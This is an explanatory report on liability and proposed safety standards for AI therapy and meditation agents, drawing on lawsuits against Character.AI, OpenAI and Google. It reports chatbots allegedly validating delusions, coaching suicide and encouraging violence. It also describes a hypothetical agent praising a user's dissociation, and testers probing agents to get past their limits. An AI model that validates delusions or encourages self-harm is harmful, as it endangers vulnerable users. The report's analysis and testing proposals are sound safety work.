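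**Causation** is usually the hardest element to prove. The user has to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the breach, which is difficult because many users were already ill. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation.

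Statistics alone will rarely settle it. If *R*₀ is the rate of suicide attempts without an agent and *R*₁ is the rate with it, the share of users' attempts that the agent caused is

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁,

assuming that it prevented none. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, so the agent would have to more than double the rate. If it raised attempts from 10 to 15 per 10,000 users, it would have caused five of the 15. But each of the 15 people could show only a 33% chance of being one of the five, and all of them could lose.

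Chat logs can provide better evidence of what caused one person's harm than is usually available for a drug or chemical injury. The man who refused the antipsychotic olanzapine after talking to ChatGPT gave its advice as a reason. A defendant can still argue that the user would have made the same choice anyway.

Death and hospital bills clearly count as damage, but many courts restrict claims for purely emotional harm. Someone who became dependent on an agent, or spent six months on a useless treatment, may therefore have no claim even if the company was careless.

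### What a human therapist owes a patient

Therapists also have more specific duties. Some of these a company could take on, while others need a person who knows the patient.

Therapists must be competent, which includes recognising patients they can't help. A maker can limit its agent to conditions for which it has evidence, and a clinic can examine that evidence before buying. The supervising clinician can judge whether the agent suits a particular patient, but Brenner and colleagues point out that clinicians can't audit every model. They hold clinicians directly responsible for tools the clinicians choose. In their view, a clinician who merely discusses a chatbot the patient already uses does not become its guarantor.

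Informed consent means that a patient agrees to treatment after learning about its risks, limits and alternatives. The maker has to supply much of this information, but a clinician can better tell whether a depressed patient has understood it. Since 18 November 2025, New Mexico has required counsellors and therapists who use AI to address consent and let clients opt out. Brenner and colleagues also describe a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a Californian provider, over AI that takes notes. The plaintiff alleges that it recorded confidential conversations without proper consent and that the clinical notes wrongly stated that patients had agreed. If these allegations are true, the provider failed in its duty even if the software worked well.

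Therapists must also keep what patients tell them confidential. HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, binds clinics and requires written assurances from companies that handle patients' information on the clinics' behalf. It generally does not cover apps that people download themselves. A legal privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised for federal cases in 1996, also usually keeps patients' conversations with a psychotherapist out of court. A conversation with software alone probably has no such protection. If a woman's business partner sued her, his lawyers might obtain what she had told a therapy agent about the firm's missing money, but usually not what she had told her psychologist.

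A maker can't create this privilege by promising it, though it can store less data. *A New Mental Health Rx* (McKay, 2025) reports that members of the FDA's advisory committee asked who would keep an agent's records. One of them, Thomas Maddox, wanted medical professionals or researchers to keep them because technology companies have different incentives. A clinic that already protects patients' files seems the natural choice, but people who use an agent without a clinic don't have that option.

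The duty to protect other people comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or the police. Other states have since adopted different versions of the rule, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

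The court based this duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, which the maker of a general-purpose assistant can deny having. OpenAI faces a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. This defence would be weaker for a company that advertises an "AI therapist". But to meet such a duty, a maker without clinicians would have to pick out the serious threats from many angry messages, then identify the user and the intended victim. A supervising clinician who already knows the patient could do this much better, provided the software passed on the threat.

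### Whether a chatbot's words are a product

Product liability gives injured users another way to seek compensation. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, so users don't have to show what a reasonable company would have done. They still have to prove that the defect, which can be a flawed design or a missing warning, caused their injury.

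Strict liability developed for objects such as cars and water heaters. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they have typically viewed software as a service. But they sometimes distinguish an app from the information it delivers. After a Lyft driver hit someone, a Florida court let the victim argue that the app was a defective product because it distracted drivers. That claim did not depend on any ideas the app expressed.

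Conway made the same distinction in *Garcia*. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages or let them block indecent content, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as applying to chatbots reasoning that courts had already used for social media.

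The line between design defects and ideas is hard to apply to a language model. A missing emergency button is a design defect, and a false statement about a medicine looks more like an idea. If a developer trains an agent to be agreeable and it agrees with a user's delusion, the response results from a design choice but reaches the user only as words, so it has features of both.

In a case over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida, his father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew his son into planning violent missions and then coached his suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, arguing that the complaints about design are really about what the chatbot said (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). If courts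 accept this argument, strict liability would cover little of what makes a therapy agent dangerous.

Defendants also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She asked whether a human had chosen to express anything when a model produced the words. FIRE, a free speech organisation, objects in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that she presumed the output was not expressive and overlooked the consequences of leaving it unprotected.

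FIRE has a point, since people do use chatbots to obtain ideas, but a finding that the output was speech would not settle whether the company is liable. Therapy consists largely of speech, and patients can sue therapists for malpractice. Companies may also be liable for output that counts as their own speech. In July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss a defamation claim over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

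### The cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that Character.AI had programmed its chatbots to pose as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports. According to her complaint, Setzer killed himself moments after telling a chatbot that he would "come home".

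Conway's May 2025 order let most of the case continue, including the claims against Google. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power for Character.AI and knew of the dangers through its own research. A component supplier can be liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a defective product. This rule matters for therapy agents, whose makers often rent a language model from a larger company. But Conway indicated that merely making technology public would not make Google a supplier.

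The judge assumed the alleged facts were true, as courts do when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so her order did not establish any of them, and no jury ever considered them. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle this case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

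Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is seeking a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). People with new claims against it may recover little even if they can prove negligence. This is one reason plaintiffs also sue the larger companies behind a product.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. If both accounts of the conversations are accurate, a jury would have to decide whether repeatedly telling a user to seek help is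 reasonable care when the same chatbot also gives dangerous replies.

A California court order of 3 February 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, brought *Raine* and other lawsuits together in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of the cases, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes five that concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Coordination makes the cases easier to manage but does not determine liability. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

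Another case concerns harm to someone other than the user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a related case in state court was not a reason to dismiss or pause the lawsuit (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was responsible.

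Some plaintiffs use licensing law to prove carelessness. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish a breach of duty. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. An injured user in Illinois might try a similar argument with the state's AI therapy law, even though that law creates no right to sue. The user would still have to prove that the breach caused the injury.

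### Meditation teachers and retreat centres

A meditation teacher, like anyone else, must take reasonable care not to injure people. Professional codes specify what this involves more clearly than court rulings do. Courts can treat codes such as those of Oxford Mindfulness and BAMBA as evidence of reasonable care, but do not have to follow them.

The closest well-known ruling is *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, in which the parents of a 24-year-old man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no legal duty to refer him to one. A meditation teacher or the maker of a meditation agent could make the same argument. But *Nally* concerned a failure to prevent a suicide, so it would be less help to a teacher whose instructions had caused the crisis.

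Retreat leaders can be liable for putting participants in physical danger. Three people died after a sweat lodge ceremony that James Arthur Ray led in Arizona in 2009, and a jury convicted him of negligent homicide. It is much easier to identify heat as a cause of death than silence or ten hours a day of breath meditation.

A residential retreat centre may owe its students a greater duty of care than a teacher who sees them weekly. Hospitals owe a special duty to patients in their custody because staff can supervise and restrain them. A retreat centre does not lock people in, but some centres collect phones, forbid conversation and press students not to leave early. If staff knew that a student had not slept for four nights, a lawyer could argue that the centre had taken enough control over the student to owe them help. Many centres ask students to sign waivers, which US courts often enforce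 against claims of ordinary carelessness but generally not against claims of recklessness.

The maker of an app has much less control over users than a retreat centre does. But it can record that someone has meditated for nine hours and reported no sleep, which a teacher might never learn. The more a company knows about a user's condition, the harder it is to argue that it could not have foreseen harm to that user.

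### When a product disappears or changes

A therapist who stops treating a patient who still needs care, without reasonable notice or a referral, can be liable for abandonment. Retiring therapists therefore tell their patients in advance, suggest other therapists and arrange for someone to keep the records.

When Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025, its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the decision largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Some users lost a program they had talked to for years. A user who claimed abandonment would first have to show that the company had accepted a therapist's obligations, and most consumer apps' terms let the company end the service at any time. Stricter regulation could protect future users but also contribute to closures that leave current users without support.

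A company can also remove what users relied on without closing the product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. In 2023, users of the companion chatbot Replika grieved after an update ended its erotic role play. But a duty never to change an agent would be dangerous, since the new version may be safer. GPT-4o itself features in many of the lawsuits against OpenAI.

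A proposal to recognise "discontinuation effects" would treat harm from losing an agent as a risk of the product. The term comes from drug treatment, where stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause symptoms that differ from a return of the depression. The comparison is useful because someone who feels worse after an agent closes may be grieving for it, may have lost a treatment that was working, or may have relapsed for another reason. Only the grief is plainly a discontinuation effect. Evidence that users grow attached to warm chatbots makes such effects plausible, but does not show how often they are serious. Researchers could measure them by randomly assigning users of a closing service to a sudden or gradual end.

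A clinic can fulfil a duty to continue care when a tool's maker is bankrupt and cannot. Brenner and colleagues advise clinicians who choose a tool to settle in advance whether patients can export or delete their data, what would replace the tool and how care would continue without it. They also suggest agreeing whether patients will taper or stop their use when therapy ends. People who found the tool themselves have nobody to make this plan with, so the maker's notice and referrals matter more for them.

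### Whether liability would make companies refuse distressed users

A company that fears lawsuits may decide that serving people in distress is not worth the risk. Some critics expect broad liability to do wider damage. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that such lawsuits could destroy the AI industry. AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that refusing to treat chatbot output as speech would deter the development of AI tools.

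Strict liability could lead companies to turn away distressed users, because a company pays for the harm it causes but earns nothing extra for the harm it prevents. For example, an agent with a million distressed users might prevent 30 deaths a year and cause ten. If each death it caused cost the company $5 million, strict liability would come to $50 per user a year. A company that earned $40 per user would turn these people away, and 20 more of them would die each year.

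In November 2025, after several families sued, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The change may have protected many of them, but some probably lost a source of comfort.

Supporters of liability can reply that negligence law does not make companies pay for every death. If reasonable precautions would have prevented four of the ten, the company would owe $20 per user and could afford to stay. It could also avoid most of that cost by taking the precautions. The objection is therefore much stronger against strict liability than against negligence. But companies also pay to defend cases they win, and juries may find carelessness where there was none. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by protecting companies that follow a tested safety protocol, although Utah's version does not block lawsuits by injured users.

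Refusing to help can also lead to liability. US law does not usually require strangers to rescue one another, but someone who begins to help can be liable for carelessly leaving the person worse off. A therapy agent that cut off a suicidal user mid-conversation might expose its maker to such a claim. A company that at sign-up rejected everyone with a history of suicidal thoughts would probably avoid the claim, because it never began to help them.

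## What a safety standard should require

A court deciding whether a company was careless will want to know what a careful company does. Professional and technical bodies have begun to describe this, but almost everything they have published is advice.

### Advice, drafts and binding rules

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers meditation apps and general-purpose assistants as well as chatbots built for emotional support. The association advises against using any of them in place of a clinician. It wants independent auditors to examine products intended for wellness or mental health before release, and human reviewers to keep checking a representative sample of conversations afterwards. Companies do not have to comply, and the advisory does not set a pass mark for the audits.

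The World Health Organization's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) describes a WHO-supported workshop of more than 30 experts, whose recommendations are not a WHO standard. The experts wanted governments and companies to address every kind of generative AI, including products not designed for mental health. One participant, Caroline Figueroa, said agreement was urgently needed on how to refer people in crisis.

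Britain is close to having a technical standard for clinical studies of digital mental health products that count as medical devices, BSI's *PAS 709:2026 Digital healthcare* (2026). According to MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, this draft code of practice covers control groups, safety measures and follow-up, and will appear in early 2027. The code should help companies design trials, but it does not set rules for the product's behaviour, such as when an agent must stop a session. MHRA (2026) has also announced a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can work with the regulator to try out ways of managing AI risks.

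Makers of medical devices in Great Britain must by law report serious incidents, and stronger regulations on monitoring devices after sale took effect there on 16 June 2025. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* (2025) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions. Patients can also report problems through the regulator's Yellow Card website. But the makers' duty to report probably does not cover a meditation agent sold for relaxation, because it applies only to medical devices.

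Companies are free to ignore most of the other material. The Consumer Technology Association's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) is a US industry standard. Under its opening notice, companies may sell products that don't conform to it. *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools safe for users* (Moss, 2025) announces the "relational safeguards" that a British counselling society has published for AI tools. Balcombe and colleagues describe an Australian handbook of 13 questions for organisations that deploy such tools. The questions cover safeguards such as a named person with the clinical authority to veto a tool.

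None of these documents includes evidence that products following it injure fewer people. TechTarget's *New framework aims to drive ethical AI use in mental health* describes VERA-MH, an open-source safety test for chatbots that the company Spring Health released in October 2025. The test shows whether a chatbot meets its criteria, but not whether meeting them protects anyone. In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, Yang and Ha (2026) propose detailed controls for software that helps counsellors with records and risk assessment, but acknowledge that their framework does not itself establish safety. Anyone writing a standard now has to work from evidence about particular dangers, and should expect to revise the standard.

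### Before the first session

The developer should state in plain words who the product is for, what it does and what it will refuse to do. An outside tester can then check those limits by trying to get around them. With a meditation agent, the tester might ask in a hundred different ways for a diagnosis of panic disorder, or for approval to stop an antidepressant, and count how often the agent complies. The tester should also compare the product's advertising with its stated purpose.

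The developer then needs to screen new users for contraindications and decide how to respond to each answer. A history of psychosis or mania might lead to a call with a clinician, and a history of trauma might lead to shorter sessions with the eyes open. The 2019 version of Brown University's *Meditation Safety Toolbox* offers screening tools and sample safety plans, but it predates meditation agents built on language models.

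Researchers already automate part of this screening. Under the trial plan in *Examining the Dose-Response Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Interventions on Well-Being*, anyone who reports even mild depression or slight suicidal thoughts during screening sees a message referring them to psychological services. An outsider can test an app's screening by signing up with invented histories and checking whether the app responds to each one as the developer promised.

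Developers should name the possible adverse effects when they ask users for consent. A developer could write, "Some people who meditate feel anxious, sleep badly, relive upsetting memories or feel unreal. If this happens to you, stop and tell us." In The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown neuroscience lab devises novel guidelines to measure, study negative effects* (2021), Willoughby Britton says that many people who come to Cheetah House feel betrayed because nobody warned them.

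A standard should require a warning even though people who expect a symptom are more likely to notice or develop it. To limit this effect, the warning should be worded calmly and say how common the symptoms are. An outsider can check whether consent was informed by asking a sample of new users, a week after they consent, what could go wrong and what they would do about it. The warning has failed if most of them remember only that they tapped "agree".

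### During use

The developer should publish how quickly a human will respond to a user in trouble and what that person is qualified to do. The American Psychological Association asks for rigorously tested escalation pathways, including immediate contact details for human services such as the 988 crisis line. That is a sensible minimum, but a meditator who feels unreal may need help from someone who knows about meditation, and many crisis line volunteers won't have that knowledge.

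Auditors could simulate a crisis at three in the morning and time the response. A manager should know about the exercise and be able to end it if a real user needs help. If software selects which cases to escalate, the auditors also need its rates of missed crises and false alarms.

The evidence for limiting the length and intensity of practice is weaker. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* cites a survey in which unwanted effects were more common with longer sessions, but people who choose long sessions may differ in other ways. A cautious developer could cap a beginner's daily practice, repeat the screening questions before raising the cap, and stop raising it when a user reports distress or feeling unreal. The exact cap would be a matter of judgment, but total hours of practice are a better basis for it than months of practice, which Haberlin's thresholds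 use.

The developer should put the cap on meditation time in ordinary program code, outside the language model, so that a user can't talk the agent out of it. An outsider can test the cap by pleading with the agent for more time. Users can still meditate for three hours on their own, but the agent should not encourage them to.

### Asking about specific harms

A developer who waits for complaints will hear about few of the harms. Britton told The Brown Daily Herald that students often keep quiet because the teacher has power over them, or because they think suffering is part of the process. Brown University adds that therapists and doctors may reinterpret a complaint as a sign that the treatment is working. Researchers have often failed to ask about harms, too. In a review of nearly 7,000 studies of meditation, fewer than 1% had measured adverse effects. Trials of digital mental health products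 do better, but only 26% reported adverse events in their main results paper, according to a study cited by the MHRA.

Britton's group set out 24 recommendations for monitoring harms. These include asking about the type of symptom, how long it lasted and whether the person expected it. The group favours specific questions, asked in private by someone other than the teacher. The questions should also cover how the experience affected the person's life, since reliving a trauma may help one person and destabilise another.

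An app could apply these recommendations with a short weekly form. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* used a ten-item scale with statements such as "I had trouble thinking clearly and/or making decisions". Participants rated each item from "never" to "longer than 1 month". Separate questions covered how badly and for how long the experiences had impaired their ability to function. Brown University invites researchers to request a copy of the scale, so a company should ask permission before building it into a product.

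The form should be separate from the conversation with the agent, and an independent group should receive the answers. If a user reports impairment lasting more than a day, a human should contact them. The form should also go to people who have stopped using the app. In the larger trial that Canby and colleagues analysed, people with a history of childhood sexual abuse were more likely to drop out, so a survey of active users could miss some of the people at greatest risk.

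The dose-response trial has a simpler system. Each week, the researchers plan to ask participants whether they believe meditation may have caused them an adverse event, and to ask further questions only if they say yes. An app could easily copy this, but someone who enjoys feeling numb would probably answer no to the general question and never see the specific ones.

A record of harms does not show what caused them. Matthew Hirshberg, who co-wrote the Healthy Minds app study, made this objection in the Herald to Britton's work. An app can partly answer it by asking users what happened in the past week, without asking them to judge the cause, and by asking the same questions of people who haven't started yet. A company could randomly assign some consenting users to start two weeks later. If 12% of those waiting and 15% of those meditating reported sleeping badly (invented figures), meditation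 would account for about 3 cases per 100 people meditating, allowing for chance variation.

An outsider can check the records by contacting a random sample of current and former users and asking them the same questions. If they report far more harm than the company has on file, the company's system for recording harm isn't working.

### Updates and closure

Developers should keep a fixed set of test conversations and rerun it whenever they change the model, its instructions or its safeguards. They should leave the old version in place until the new one passes. Yang and Ha include a "version lock" among their controls for a similar reason.

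Retesting costs much less than a clinical trial. Software can run a few thousand conversations with each version overnight, enough to detect a rise in dangerous replies from 1% to 2%. But developers may tune their product to a test they know well, so an outside tester should also keep a secret set of test conversations and run it on each new version.

Short tests will miss harm that builds up slowly. Balcombe and colleagues give the example of a user who consults a chatbot before every decision for weeks and puts off seeing a clinician, although no single reply is harmful. To catch this, the developer needs to simulate conversations over many sessions and follow real users after an update.

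Before launch, the developer should also write a plan for closing the product. The plan might promise 60 days' notice, a copy of each user's records, referrals, and a call from a human to anyone in difficulty at the time. Since a bankrupt company can't pay for this, the money should be in a separate account from the start. An outsider can confirm that the money exists, then export a test user's records and ask a clinician whether they are usable. The same plan could apply when a company makes a major change to an agent's personality.

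### Requirements that rise with risk

Safety requirements should match the risk, which depends on how ill the users are, how far the software adapts to them and whether anyone is monitoring their use of it. A recording of ocean sounds, for example, has little need for a clinician on duty overnight. The table shows how four of the requirements could change with the level of risk.

| Product | Screening | Human cover | Record of harms | Evidence before release |
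|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed relaxation audio | A short warning | Helpline numbers | A simple way to report a problem | A qualified teacher checks every recording |
| Adaptive meditation agent | Questions at sign-up and before practice gets longer | A trained person within a day, and a crisis service at once | Specific questions every week | Simulated conversations and a trial against recordings |
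| Supervised therapy agent | Assessment by a clinician | A clinician on call at all hours | Weekly questions, with serious incidents reported to the regulator | A randomised trial with an active control |
| Unsupervised agent for severe illness | No adequate method without a clinician | A clinician on call at all hours | Close follow-up of every user | Not ready for sale, and studied only under clinical supervision |

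Users of a supervised therapy agent are usually sicker than users of a meditation agent, but a clinician knows them, which makes screening and escalation easier. An unsupervised agent for severe illness has the sickest users and no clinician who knows them. If its maker provided round-the-clock clinicians to follow every user closely, that would restore much of the supervision the product was meant to do without.

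Yang and Ha use a similar scale for counselling software, from level 0 (offline research) to level 4 (autonomous use). Moving up a level requires evidence of safety at the level below, and they advise against level 4 on current evidence. A standard for consumer products should also apply stricter requirements when a product starts acting like one at a higher level. If a meditation agent starts giving users exercises to treat their panic attacks, it should have to meet the requirements for a therapy agent until its maker stops it from giving them.

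### A voice agent and a user who feels unreal

A hypothetical voice agent guides daily meditation and remembers its users. In her first week, a woman tells it that she was abused as a child. In her fifth week, she says she feels as if she were watching her life through glass, and that the feeling is rather peaceful. The agent congratulates her on her progress and suggests moving from 15 minutes of guided practice to 40 minutes of silence.

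The maker sells the agent for "calm and focus". When the agent treated her feeling of unreality as progress, it interpreted a possible symptom, which is outside that purpose. The statement of limits should rule out such interpretations, and testers should have tried to provoke them.

The agent had her trauma history in its memory but did not use it. Given that history, a good screening rule would still have let her meditate, but would have blocked longer or silent practice until a human had spoken to her. Even short sessions can be difficult for some people. Canby and colleagues cite a study of college students in which those with more trauma-related symptoms were more distressed after a single five-minute practice.

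The agent should not assume that a user who is dissociating is safe because she seems calm, since even pleasant dissociation can precede lasting impairment. It should ask how she is sleeping and whether she is coping at work, rather than asking her to rate the session.

Silence would also make matters worse because the agent would receive no information for 40 minutes unless she spoke, whereas it can check on her every few minutes during a guided session. The session limit should therefore freeze at 15 minutes or less as soon as she mentions feeling unreal. The agent should suspend the practice that day, suggest that she open her eyes and move around, and tell her that someone will call.

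If a user has felt unreal for six days and missed two deadlines, but is sleeping and thinking clearly, she needs to talk to a clinician, or a teacher trained in these problems, within days. The company should record how long she felt unreal and that it affected her work, without assuming that meditation caused it. If she later wants to try silent practice, she needs to give fresh consent, because she originally agreed to short guided sessions.

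The American Psychological Association recommends limiting an AI's memory so that users don't come to feel they have a continuous relationship with it. But an agent that forgot about the abuse would be more dangerous to this woman. The developer could keep a short safety record, which she can see and correct, and have the agent forget the rest of what she says about her life.

Her conversation should then be added to the fixed test set, with variations. In one version she finds the feeling frightening, and in another she mentioned the abuse 40 sessions ago. A new model that recommends silence in any of them should not go on sale. If the company closes while she is still in difficulty, she should be among the first people it calls.

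### Problems in practice

Screening by self-report fails when people don't know the answer or don't want to give it. If 200 of 10,000 new users had a history of psychosis or mania and 70% of them disclosed it, the screening would miss 60. The trauma questionnaire in Canby and colleagues' larger trial includes three questions meant to identify people who play down their past, but the consistency between the answers was only 0.29, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Users who expect to be turned away have a reason to lie, so a developer can encourage honesty by using most answers to adapt the practice rather than to exclude people. The agent should also watch every user for warning signs, including those who passed the screening.

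Keeping a person on duty at all hours is expensive for small companies. A week has 168 hours, so it takes about five staff, allowing for holidays and illness. At $100,000 each, they would cost $500,000 a year, which is $50 per user for an app with 10,000 users. For an app with a million users it would be 50 cents, although one person on duty could not serve them all. Twenty small companies could share a team for about $2.50 per user, but the team would need a summary of each caller's practice and history, shared with the caller's permission. Sending everyone to a public crisis line costs a company nothing, but it shifts the cost to services that may already be overstretched.

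Automatic checks may save less staff time than companies hope. Yang and Ha ran simple rules over 139 AI-written counselling summaries to look for signs of problems such as unsupported statements or exaggerated diagnoses, and the rules flagged 127. Most of those flags may have been false alarms, but a person would have had to read nearly every summary to find out.

Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. The American Psychological Association wants humans to audit real conversations, but it also wants strict limits on how companies use what users confide. Yang and Ha removed the counselling transcripts from their published data and left only labels and flags, so outsiders can't check whether each flag was right. An auditor could instead read a small random sample of conversations on the company's own computers, with users' consent and names removed. Users who refuse may differ from those who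 agree, so the auditor should report how many refused.

The hardest problem is a general-purpose assistant whose maker never adopts the standard. Outsiders can test the assistant's replies with VERA-MH, or by posing as the woman who feels unreal, and publish the results. But they can't inspect the company's harm records or staffing unless the company agrees or the law requires it. A voluntary standard would therefore apply mainly to companies that were already trying to be careful.

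Clinicians could supply some of the missing information. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed psychologists about patients who used chatbots. According to the medical news site epocrates, 36% reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions, while 68% said these patients felt supported or validated. Only 6.3% of those invited took part, and psychologists with a worrying case may have been more likely to reply. A permanent reporting system like Yellow Card, open to clinicians and patients and covering every chatbot, would collect such cases even if the chatbot's maker did not cooperate.
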